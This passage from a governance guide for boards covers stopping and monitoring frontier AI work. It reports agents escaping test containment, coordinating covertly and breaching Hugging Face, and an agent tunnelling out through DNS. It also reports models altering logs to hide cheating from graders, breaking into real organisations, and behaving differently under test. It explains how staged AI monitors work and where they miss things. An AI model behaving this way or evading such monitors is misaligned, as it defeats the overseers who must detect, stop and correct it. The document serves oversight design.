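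Many companies have policies, incident plans or automatic controls that can be mistaken for pre-authorised decisions. A policy sets an aim or a limit, such as a ban on agents opening outside connections, but may leave open what staff should do if an agent opens one. An incident plan lists steps and telephone numbers, and often includes a line such as "consider disconnecting the system", which leaves the hardest choice to whoever is on duty. An automatic control is a mechanism, such as a program that cuts a network connection. It can carry out a pre-authorised decision, but it can also be a supplier's default setting that no executive considered. A director can find out which of these the company has by asking the person on duty whether she could disconnect the system now and who would have to agree. If she would have to call someone first, the company has an incident plan rather than a pre-authorised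 decision.

### Nine roundtables in Australia

In June and July 2026, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables on frontier AI for the Australian financial industry. More than 600 people attended from over 380 organisations, ranging from banks to mortgage brokers and including some suppliers that financial firms depend on. Participants said their boards had become more interested in frontier AI, in many cases after reading Anthropic's blog post about the risks of its Mythos model. They also said that unclear triggers and poor delegation could disrupt a response as badly as weak technical controls.

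Boards have been advised to settle several matters before a crisis, including the firm's appetite for risk, who may escalate, how far to rely on suppliers, what to restore first and how to communicate. Boards discuss risk appetite every year anyway, but they need to make a point of settling the order of recovery and the authority to escalate, because a duty manager may need those answers on a Sunday night.

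The regulators' paper on the roundtables ends with questions for boards about whether the firm has already made its key decisions on escalation, shutdown, recovery and communications, and whether it has tested them under pressure. A firm should treat any such decision that it would debate for the first time during an incident as a "priority gap". A director without technical knowledge can apply this test by asking three managers separately who is authorised to disconnect the payment system and comparing their answers.

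The paper is more useful as advice than as evidence, because the firms were talking to their own supervisors and the regulators did not publish how many firms had such a gap. The test is also too broad if a board applies it to every decision, since no firm can foresee every choice. It makes most sense for decisions that would take longer to debate than the response window allows.

### Building the decision

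A company can start by working out the response window for each critical system and listing the actions that a committee would take too late. The list will usually include shutting something down, disconnecting from somebody, restoring services in a certain order and telling people outside. For an invented bank, part of it might look like this:

| Decision | Trigger | Who acts | Who may reverse it |
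|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off an agent that moves money | It tries to reach a system outside its approved list | Automatic control, or the duty engineer if the control fails | Head of operations and head of security together |
| Cut the connection to a software supplier | The supplier reports an intrusion, or its account logs in as an administrator without a booked job | Security duty manager | Head of security, after the supplier shows that the account is safe |
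| Restore payments first, then card services, then the website | Two or more of these fail together | Operations duty manager | Chief executive |
| Telephone the owner of another system | Evidence that the bank's own agent has entered it | Security duty manager, within an hour | Nobody, since a call cannot be taken back |

Companies tend to forget the last row. *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?*, an opinion column in Help Net Security, urges boards to discuss who would contact the victim if their AI broke into another company. OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. A duty manager with a contact number and the authority to call it could have done so in an afternoon.

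A good trigger is something the person on duty can see without knowing its cause. "Suspicious behaviour" is a poor trigger because two sensible people can disagree about whether it has occurred. If OpenAI had had a rule in June to stop any test in which separate agents exchanged messages, its responders would not have needed to interpret what they saw.

The rule can also set a default for when staff remain unsure. Under the rule OpenAI adopted in August, staff are expected to pause if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity, so the pause could come nearly an hour after the activity is flagged. That would have been too slow to keep Hugging Face's first credentials from spreading.

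Someone must hold stop authority at all times. A manager who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128. The four alerts in OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face attack and of a later incident in September all came on weekends. If the holder answers nine calls out of ten, adding an equally reliable deputy raises the chance of reaching at least one of them to 99%, provided the two miss calls independently. The holder also needs the passwords and permissions to carry out the stop, preferably from home.

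An engineer with the authority to stop a system will use it only if she expects her superiors to back her. The company can promise in writing not to penalize anyone for stopping a system in good faith, even if the alarm proves false. The promise is more believable if the company covers the lost work from a central budget rather than her team's. Managers should also ask people who waited to explain why, because otherwise only those who stop a system have to justify their decision.

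Within a day or so, somebody who was not involved should review the stop to find out what happened, whether the trigger worked and what else the same fault could affect. Restarting deserves more caution than stopping, so while one person can stop a test, two should agree to restart it, and at least one of them should have no stake in its results. They can write down the conditions for restarting in advance, for example that staff have found the cause, closed the route and tried to get through it again. A reviewer with this list would have had to ask why the agents were organising themselves before approving OpenAI's restart of 7 July.

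Finally, the company has to rehearse. APRA (2026) reports that chief executives of Australian pension funds, at two meetings in June, said crisis exercises often reveal problems with delegation and communication that are not apparent from the documents. A realistic exercise starts without warning, preferably at a weekend, and the organisers record when each person notices, calls, decides and acts. In one version, they could make the automatic control fail to see whether anyone takes over. The duty engineer should stop a real but unimportant job, because a discussion won't reveal practical problems such as an expired password.

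When ASIC publicised the roundtables, its commissioner Simone Constant asked for "well-tested response plans". An exercise tests a decision only if it continues until someone has to make it.

### How likely must the harm be?

Most people would hesitate to stop an expensive test because of something that will probably turn out to be harmless. Simple arithmetic shows when they should do it anyway. Suppose a stop costs a developer $3 million in lost computing and staff time and would avert $500 million of harm. If *p* is the probability that the harm will otherwise occur, stopping pays on average when

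*p × $500 million > $3 million*

This is true whenever *p* is above 0.6%. A manager who waits until harm is more likely than not is waiting for *p* to pass 50%, about 83 times that threshold. At 50%, the expected loss from continuing is $250 million.

The threshold is the cost of stopping divided by the harm that stopping would avert, so it rises if the stop comes late. If attackers have already copied half the data, stopping might avert only $250 million in harm, which would double the threshold to 1.2%.

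A low threshold produces many false alarms. At exactly 0.6%, the company would stop about 167 times, at a cost of $501 million, to avert one loss of $500 million, so it would roughly break even. If an alarm came every week and staff stopped the test each time, the company would spend $156 million a year. That would be worthwhile only if a disaster of this size would otherwise happen at least once every 3.2 years. This calculation leaves out fatigue, and staff will probably respond more slowly after fifty false alarms.

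Adding a cheaper first step helps more than raising the threshold. Suppose one of 200 alarms is real and would lead to $500 million of harm. Stopping the test for every alarm would cost $600 million, which is more than the harm. The duty engineer could instead freeze the agents and their network access for half an hour, at a cost of $100,000 each time. If staff can clear nine out of ten false alarms during the freeze, the company pays $20 million for 200 freezes and $63 million for the 21 or so full stops that remain. It then spends $83 million to avert $500 million of harm, provided the freeze contains the agents.

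Executives should calculate the probabilities when they choose the triggers, using whatever records they have of past alarms. They should not expect the duty engineer to repeat the calculation at three in the morning, when it is too hard to tell a probability of 0.6% from one of 0.3%.

Executives also have to choose whose losses to count. If other people would bear most of the $500 million loss and the developer counts only the $50 million it expects to pay, its threshold for stopping rises to 6%, ten times what it should be. Stopping can also harm outsiders. A bank that switches off its payment system as a precaution may leave thousands of people without their wages, so the right first step may be to move payments to an older system.

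### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because its software malfunctioned and nobody disconnected it. The US securities regulator, the SEC, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

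In the days before the incident, a technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading began at 9:30, this server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

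From about 8:01, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the old function and could have warned them of the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so the firm missed the chance to fix the fault in the 89 minutes before the market opened.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function began to run on those as well.

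The SEC concluded that Knight had needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a faulty system. The technicians' attempted repair failed because they misunderstood the system. The guidance should have been about disconnecting because they could have disconnected the system without understanding it, once they saw that the account was far over its limit.

If the loss built up evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting after five minutes would have saved roughly $409 million. This estimate is crude because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that stopped certain strategies when they passed a limit on profit or loss.

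The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that are evidently mistaken. Refusing an order is therefore a pre-authorised decision, since people choose the limits calmly in advance and software applies them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

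In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he had not noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed certificates with a similar error before he received his. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The certificate made a named person answerable, but it could not substitute for the missing limit.

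Knight had also had an earlier accident, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send mistaken orders. A review after a false or genuine alarm should check whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

### Nuclear operators

Staff in nuclear plants have long had the kind of authority that Knight's technicians lacked. American regulations let operators depart from the conditions of a plant's licence in an emergency if they must act immediately to protect the public and no action the licence allows appears adequate. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, but does not need permission from the head office. The plant can act first but must tell the regulator within an hour.

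An incident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows why people need this authority even where machines are supposed to act. On 25 February 1983 the automatic protection system sent a signal to shut down a reactor, but the equipment did not respond. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that the same equipment had failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, and the plant had restarted with the fault still there. The regulator afterwards told plants to establish the cause of any unplanned shutdown, and how the safety equipment had performed, before restarting.

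AI developers cannot copy all of this. Reactor operators hold personal licences and practise on simulators, and engineers know fairly precisely how a reactor behaves when something breaks. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a new frontier model. This is a reason to give duty staff more freedom to stop the model, since they are less able to predict what will happen if they don't. AI developers could also adopt the rule about restarting, which requires no special knowledge of physics.

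### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause was mostly a decision that executives had time to consider. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In August, amid early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it announced it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused development over safety.

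OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its isolated environments, test them with its own attacks and extend its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the pause or published what test result it required to end it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the pause ended because the work was safe or only because two weeks had passed.

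The September incident was a much better test of pre-authorised decisions. On Sunday 20 September a model in training was supposed to find information using a stored copy of the web. Its agent discovered that it could smuggle questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses. Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report:

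| Time | Event | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The first answer arrives from outside | |
| 10:02 | A monitor issues a top-priority alert | 12 minutes |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert | 3 minutes |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 2 hours 29 minutes |

The alert was genuine, and detection and the first human response were both fast. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35, but they stopped it two hours later.

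NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the expected automatic stop never came, which caused "confusion" about whether the run should end. Staff apparently assumed that no stop was due because the automatic control had not triggered one. The operator at Salem concluded the opposite in about half a minute. A company can prevent this misunderstanding by adding a sentence to the rule saying that if an automatic stop fails, the person on duty must stop the run manually.

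The harm was trivial this time. The agent learned that Paris is the capital of France and then sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But four of those questions asked for ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a wider connection. With a more useful answer, the agent could have done more harm in the remaining two hours.

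OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It was the second pause in three months, and its conditions for restarting were clearer than in August. OpenAI said that before restarting it would confirm that it had closed the gap, then attack the system again to look for others. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met these conditions. It also decided never to resume training that model. The model's safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident disproved this. Written assumptions are a useful basis for a trigger, because a company can agree in advance to stop if one of them fails.

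In November the company introduced a system called Control Room, which removes most of the delay between a decision to stop a research job and the stop itself. Every job has an identification number, and before a model produces any output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitor has ordered a stop, the job gets nothing more from the model, even if the job's own program keeps running. A stop takes at most 35 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, and the models also stop if the system itself breaks down.

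Those 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide how to respond. On 20 September, Control Room would have saved little if staff had still spent two and a half hours deciding whether to use it. The more important change is that work now pauses automatically when a research model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). With that trigger and a working switch, the September run would have ended within 13 minutes of the first outside answer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often the trigger stops jobs or how many alarms were false, so nobody outside the company can judge yet whether the trigger is well chosen.

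Less is public about Anthropic. It said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of that month, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had earlier reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found cases where its models had crossed from simulated targets into real systems. Because the review was retrospective, it found these cases too late for anyone to stop the runs. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has not said who decided on the pause.

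*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes two bills in the US Congress. One would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and the other would leave that decision to the companies. A minister would usually hear of an incident far too late to stop something like the September run. The power would be more useful against a company that knew of a danger and refused to act for days. Even then, shutting down a large model could be difficult because it may run in many data centres, some of which the company does not control.

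### Petrov and the case against automatic response

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the system, which was new. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

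The Help Net Security column uses his story to argue that removing human judgement lets mistakes happen "at machine speed". This is a good argument against automatic retaliation. If the Soviet Union had fired back at a false alarm, it would have caused the catastrophe it feared, and nobody could have reversed it. Retaliating would have done about as much harm as a real attack, so a small probability of attack could not have justified it.

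Stopping an AI test is different because, although it costs money, staff can usually restart the test later. A company can therefore accept Petrov's lesson and still automate its stops, if it automates only actions that are reversible and do little damage compared with the harm they are meant to prevent. An automatic counter-attack on a suspected intruder's computers would fail this condition. So might automatic deletion of a bank's records, or an automatic disconnection that leaves a hospital without its systems.

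Petrov is also a risky model for duty staff, because people remember him for being right. The responders at OpenAI on 27 June also used context and judgement to decide that an alarming signal did not call for action. They had good reasons, but two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face. If a company tells its engineers to be like Petrov, some of them will explain away a genuine alarm. A better use of judgement is to let an engineer press the stop button when something looks wrong, even if no trigger condition applies. To cancel a stop that a trigger requires, she would need a second person and a written reason.

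### False alarms and convenient rules

An attacker who knows what triggers a company's emergency measures can set them off on purpose. If two strange logins are enough to disconnect a bank's payments, a criminal can cut off payments by faking two. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the exact conditions secret and starting with a narrow measure, such as blocking one account. It cannot remove the risk entirely, because attackers can still exploit any trigger that is easy to set off.

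False alarms raised in good faith do damage more slowly. After each one, the team that lost work will ask for a higher threshold, usually with a reasonable-sounding argument. If managers agree every time, only a disaster will eventually set off the trigger. Reviewing the triggers on fixed dates is safer, with a count of all the alarms and the disruption they caused, and with someone outside the affected team proposing changes. The reviewers should be able to lower thresholds too. They will also find some triggers that never prevent anything, and removing those is one of the better ways to keep staff alert to the rest.

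Rules written in advance can also give executives an excuse. After a disaster, a chief executive might say that no trigger had applied, or that the engineer on duty had followed the procedure. Such rules can divide a decision among so many people that nobody seems to have made it. At Knight, the chief executive signed a statement about processes, and the eight people below him had signed much the same thing.

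Each pre-authorised decision should name the executive accountable for the rule as well as the engineer who applies it. The executive signs the decision and records why she chose that trigger, which losses she counted and how many false alarms she expected. After an incident, a board or regulator can compare these reasons with what she knew at the time. The engineer is responsible for applying the rule honestly, while responsibility for its contents, including any omissions, lies with the executive. If colleagues had reported a danger to her twice and no trigger covered it, the rule is evidence against her.

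Under the British standard of reasonable steps, such a record would probably help an executive who chose a sensible trigger that failed, but it would also expose one who copied a template. Some executives may therefore prefer to keep the decision vague and rely on being consulted during an incident. A board can reject this approach by asking, before it approves a test or a new system, what would make the company stop it and who could do so at short notice, even at night.

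## Continuous and informed oversight in practice

A board may know exactly which events should make the company stop a test and still have no way of finding out that one has happened. Oversight therefore has to be both continuous and informed, and a company can have one without the other. Oversight is continuous if nothing important runs unwatched between reviews. It is informed if the overseer can understand, question and check what other people report.

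### One without the other

OpenAI's network monitoring in June 2026 was continuous but not informed. A tool detected the agents' scanning on a Saturday, and responders traced it to a test. But the leaders who dealt with the break-in a week later did not know that agents were exchanging messages, so they could hardly ask what the messages were for.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes oversight that was informed but not continuous. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside the four companies might go rogue. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. According to the log that OpenAI published, one of its agents wrote the first known file of its own to the package server that became a message board on 20 April, five weeks after that period ended, so the assessment could not have found it.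 The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack for METR were also well informed, but they published their findings six weeks after the attack.

### What the monitors cover

Coverage is the share of a company's AI activity that people or automated systems examine. At a developer, other AI models do most of this work. These monitors read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and the commands it runs, and they flag anything suspicious.

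Before July, OpenAI's monitors mainly covered employees' use of coding agents rather than research work such as tests. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". This gap was especially dangerous because OpenAI had also switched off other safeguards for those tests. A developer could monitor 99% of its agents' work and still face serious risk if the other 1% were cyber tests. Directors should ask which work is unmonitored before they ask what percentage is covered.

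The gap is much smaller now. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, by late October OpenAI was monitoring every test and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It was also monitoring all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and most work with somewhat weaker models. In November OpenAI wrote that its monitoring covered "most internal and external deployment settings" and all employee use of models with tools. It did not specify which settings were not monitored.

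NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI checks its agents in stages, because having a strong model read everything would be expensive. Cheap classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the reasoning and actions behind whatever they flag. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an AI investigator searches the agent's earlier work and can run code to test an explanation. For sensitive work, OpenAI adds an automated comparison with network records before the system decides whether to alert a person. Frontier training runs and internal Codex use skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

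The classifiers will miss some things, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. The sample therefore has only a 5% chance of including any one dangerous episode they miss. They would have to miss 14 such episodes before the sample had an even chance of including at least one, and 45 before the chance reached 90%. The sample helps engineers estimate how much the classifiers miss, but it offers little protection against a rare event.

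OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. It reports that an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. No outside party has published a check of the replay. If the gap was about 30 hours, the alert would have come late on 9 July if the breach means the first theft of data, or on 10 July if it means the first command on a Hugging Face server. But OpenAI logged agents on the public internet just after midnight on 8 July. An informed director would ask whether the company does not count that as an escape, or whether "more than 30 hours" means three days.

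### How many people it takes

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents and its monitors flag 1% of them each day. If a person needs ten minutes to review each of the 300 alerts, the developer needs 50 reviewer-hours a day.

Two reviewers on duty around the clock provide 48 hours of review a day, which is slightly too little. The backlog grows by 12 alerts a day, and after a month a new alert waits about 30 hours for a person. The company therefore needs three reviewers on duty at all times, or 504 hours a week. If each person can do 30 hours of careful reviewing a week, that takes 17 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, less than two of the $3 million stops in the earlier calculation.

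Even this staffing fails when many alerts arrive together. About 1,200 agents found OpenAI's message board in July. If each had set off an alert, reviewing them one at a time would have taken 200 hours, or almost three days for three reviewers. The agents reached Hugging Face's source code less than two days after they first reached its confidential data. Software that groups alerts with the same cause would help more than extra staff, because one reviewer could then see the 1,200 alerts as one large incident.

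A company can also let an AI investigator dismiss most alerts. If the investigator dismissed nine out of ten, people would have only five hours of work a day, but no one would see the alerts it dismissed by mistake. The company would need to give reviewers a random sample of the dismissed alerts and tell the board how often the reviewers disagreed with the investigator.

The relevant measure of how soon a person looks is time to human attention, which runs from an agent's action until someone starts examining it. The number of reviewers alone doesn't show this. OpenAI did very well by this measure in September, when a person was looking at the escape about 15 minutes after it began. Checks can also come late because OpenAI's reviewer reads frontier training runs and internal Codex sessions at the end of each turn, or when an agent condenses its earlier work to make room. An agent that worked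 for three hours in one turn could go unchecked for three hours. The company is moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart.

The person on call may also fail to answer. OpenAI says it is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. Executives should look at the longest response time as well as the average, since a company could answer 99 alerts in three minutes each and leave the hundredth unanswered over a weekend.

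### Why careful people miss things

Decades of experiments suggest that reviewers can misjudge the alerts they look at, particularly when real problems are rare and an automated system has already classified them. The staffing calculation assumes that reviewers make no such errors.

To study why radar operators missed submarines, Norman Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30%, because people who almost never find anything get into the habit of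 answering no.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to point out, while those without it noticed 97%. When the aid gave wrong advice, about two-thirds followed it, even though their instruments contradicted it.

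Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In a German experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

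None of these people were reading transcripts of AI agents. A transcript reviewer may do better than someone watching a dial, because she sets her own pace and can ask a colleague. But the conditions are otherwise discouragingly similar. Most alerts are false, and each comes with a monitor's written explanation of what probably happened.

It would help if reviewers worked in short shifts and wrote down their own judgement before seeing the monitor's. The company could also plant realistic test alerts among the real ones, as airports do by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens. Fifteen planted alerts a day would add two and a half hours to the 50 hours of review in the example. Reviewers would find something more often, and the company could measure how much they miss, which nobody can learn from real alerts alone. OpenAI plans automated probes to test whether its technical controls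 work, and planted alerts would similarly test its reviewers.

### Records, and breaches found months later

A log is a lasting record of what a system did, when, and with whose permission, which investigators can use to reconstruct events that nobody noticed at the time. The Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Institute of Company Directors made event logging one of the four main topics in their 2025–26 guidance for boards, and suggested questions directors could ask about it.

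AI agents must not be able to change their own logs. OpenAI found that some of its models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message histories so that an automated grader would not notice their cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the records that graders and monitors see. Control Room, the company's system for stopping research jobs, also improves the records. As Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), OpenAI requires each registered job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, so investigators can look up the safety argument accepted before a job began.

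Logs can reveal a great deal, but sometimes only long after the event, as a case at Anthropic shows. The company retrospectively reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, and in July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured, that they dated back to April, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The victims of the earliest tests may therefore have waited three months or more for an explanation.

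Anthropic deserves some credit for keeping useful records and searching them. Spending ten minutes reviewing each run by hand would have taken more than 23,000 hours, so a review of this size has to be largely automatic. But if Anthropic could search its records automatically in July, it could presumably have run at least part of the same search every night in April. Google's and Meta's systems also attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge, according to a New York Times article that DT Next republished.

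### Models that are harder to read

Complete coverage is of little use if the monitors cannot interpret what they read. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. In the July incident, the agents were very explicit about their deceptions, which is why OpenAI believes its current monitors would have caught them.

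In September, Not For Private Gain repeated a rumour that Astra uses a new technique that makes it more capable and cheaper to run, but harder to monitor. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about security concerns over the technique. If the reports are right, OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring of its most dangerous model weeks after an incident in which poor monitoring played a large part.

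Such a trade may sometimes be reasonable, for example if better containment makes up for weaker monitoring. But it weakens oversight, so a board should approve it openly rather than discover it in an engineering document. OpenAI has promised to publish monitorability results with future frontier reasoning models, as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its strategy. Directors could ask for these results before launch, alongside those of the previous model. Researchers are still studying what makes a model's reasoning useful for oversight, and one paper in the catalogue of OpenAI's *Safety Systems* examines the effects of training and model design.

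### What directors know

Boards can oversee little of this themselves. They depend on reports, and on knowing enough to doubt them.

In late 2025 APRA examined how a selected group of large Australian financial firms governed AI, and it published its findings in a letter on 30 April 2026. *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management* (Rockman, McQuillen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many boards were keen on AI's strategic possibilities but were still acquiring the technical knowledge to oversee it. Boards tended to rely on suppliers' material without challenging it enough. APRA feared that directors would then not fully understand how unpredictable a model can be, or how its failure would affect the firm's critical operations.

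APRA's finding is believable because its staff examined the firms instead of just sending them a questionnaire. The finding covers a few large institutions and all kinds of AI. Smaller firms probably know less, since they have fewer specialists and buy more of their technology ready-made.

In a 2025 Deloitte survey of nearly 700 directors and executives around the world, 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% the year before. Respondents were judging their own boards, and people who know little about a subject are badly placed to rate a colleague's knowledge of it, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT (2019) avoided this problem by analysing the biographies of directors at large American companies. Companies with three or more directors experienced in digital business performed better financially, but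 having only one or two made no measurable difference. The directors may not have caused the better results, because successful technology companies also attract such people. Still, the other members of a board of twelve can easily outvote a single expert, and even more easily defer to one.

Directors need to recognise when an answer avoids the question, even if they do not follow the mathematics. Having seen a few good reports helps them do this.

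### A page of measures

In a letter to Australian financial firms on 8 May, ASIC told boards to seek reports on whether controls work from end to end, rather than on how busy staff are. The evidence could come from tests, audits, past incidents and independent checks. Ashurst's *APRA and ASIC Sound the AI Alarm for Boards and Executives* adds that directors should ask management hard questions, and that the reports and minutes should show they did.

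The difference between activity and effectiveness is easy to see in an example. "Staff reviewed 27,000 alerts this quarter" describes activity. "Staff caught 41 of 50 planted alerts" describes how well the reviewing works. A developer's board could receive one page like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent activity with tools that a monitor checked | 97% | 94% | 100% |
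| Riskiest activity without a monitor | Cyber tests for an outside partner | Same | None |
| Alerts that a person reviewed within an hour | 88% | 93% | At least 95% |
| Longest wait for a person | 6 h 40 min, on a Sunday | 2 h 10 min | 1 h |
| Planted alerts that reviewers caught | 41 of 50 | 46 of 50 | At least 45 |
| Slowest stop in a drill, from order to effect | 22 min | 4 min | 5 min |
| Runs stopped, and how many proved harmless | 14, of which 11 | 9, of which 8 | No limit |
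| Exceptions to safety rules, and who approved them | 4, head of research | 1, head of research | 2 |
| Staff concerns open for more than 30 days | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Monitoring coverage has improved, and a manager presenting this page would probably begin there. A director should be more interested in how reviewers are handling the additional alerts that wider coverage produces. They now reach alerts more slowly and caught 41 of the 50 planted ones, down from 46. That fall could be chance in a sample this small, but together with the long wait on a Sunday, it is reason enough to ask whether the company hired any reviewers when it extended the monitoring.

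The second row deserves the most time. The same dangerous tests have run without a monitor for two quarters, and somebody must have allowed it. The page should name that person and include a few sentences, signed by the accountable executive, on what went wrong and what she does not know. The board should hear immediately when a measure passes its limit by a wide margin, not at the end of the quarter.

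A bank's page would look different, because the bank cannot monitor the inside of its supplier's model. APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of the AI they use, map who supplies it, and notice material changes in a model's behaviour. The bank's board could therefore ask questions that a supplier's brochure would not answer. It could ask how many critical services depend on each developer, and how long the bank ran without that developer's model in its last test. It could also ask how often a model changed without warning, and whether the bank or its customers noticed first.

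Developers often report how a model behaved in safety tests, but these results need an explanation beside them because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Models that scored higher in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A board can therefore use such scores to compare two models, but should not assume that a model scoring 98% will behave well 98% of the time in real use.

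### Internal audit and outside auditors

Everything on the page comes from the managers the board is supposed to oversee. Directors also need some information that does not come through those managers.

Internal auditors check their own company's controls and report to both management and the board's audit committee. APRA expects them to have the technical ability to assess AI, including agents, independently of the people who run it. Many firms would have to hire for this. According to Rockman and colleagues, some leading international banks have started to use AI agents to test the work of other agents. The testing agents can handle the volume, but auditors then have to show that the two sets of agents do not miss the same problems, which is a particular worry if one developer trained both.

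APRA also warned that occasional checks of samples suit AI poorly. Auditors often test only a few dozen items, which can easily miss rare violations. If one agent run in a thousand breaks the rules, a random sample of 60 runs would contain no violations 94% of the time, and the auditor would report a clean result. She would need to check about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Internal auditors can do more good by checking whether the monitoring works, for instance by planting alerts without telling the security team.

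Outside auditors have more distance from management, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories in this group then polluted less.

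Competent people can disagree about a model's safety more easily than about how much dust a factory chimney emits. Independence therefore matters more in AI audits, since an auditor who wants to please a client has more room to do so. The developer still chooses its auditor under both the White House Accord and the audits that Illinois will require. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list, or a committee of the developer's board could choose them without the executives and have a second firm repeat part of the work.

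### Evaluators inside the company

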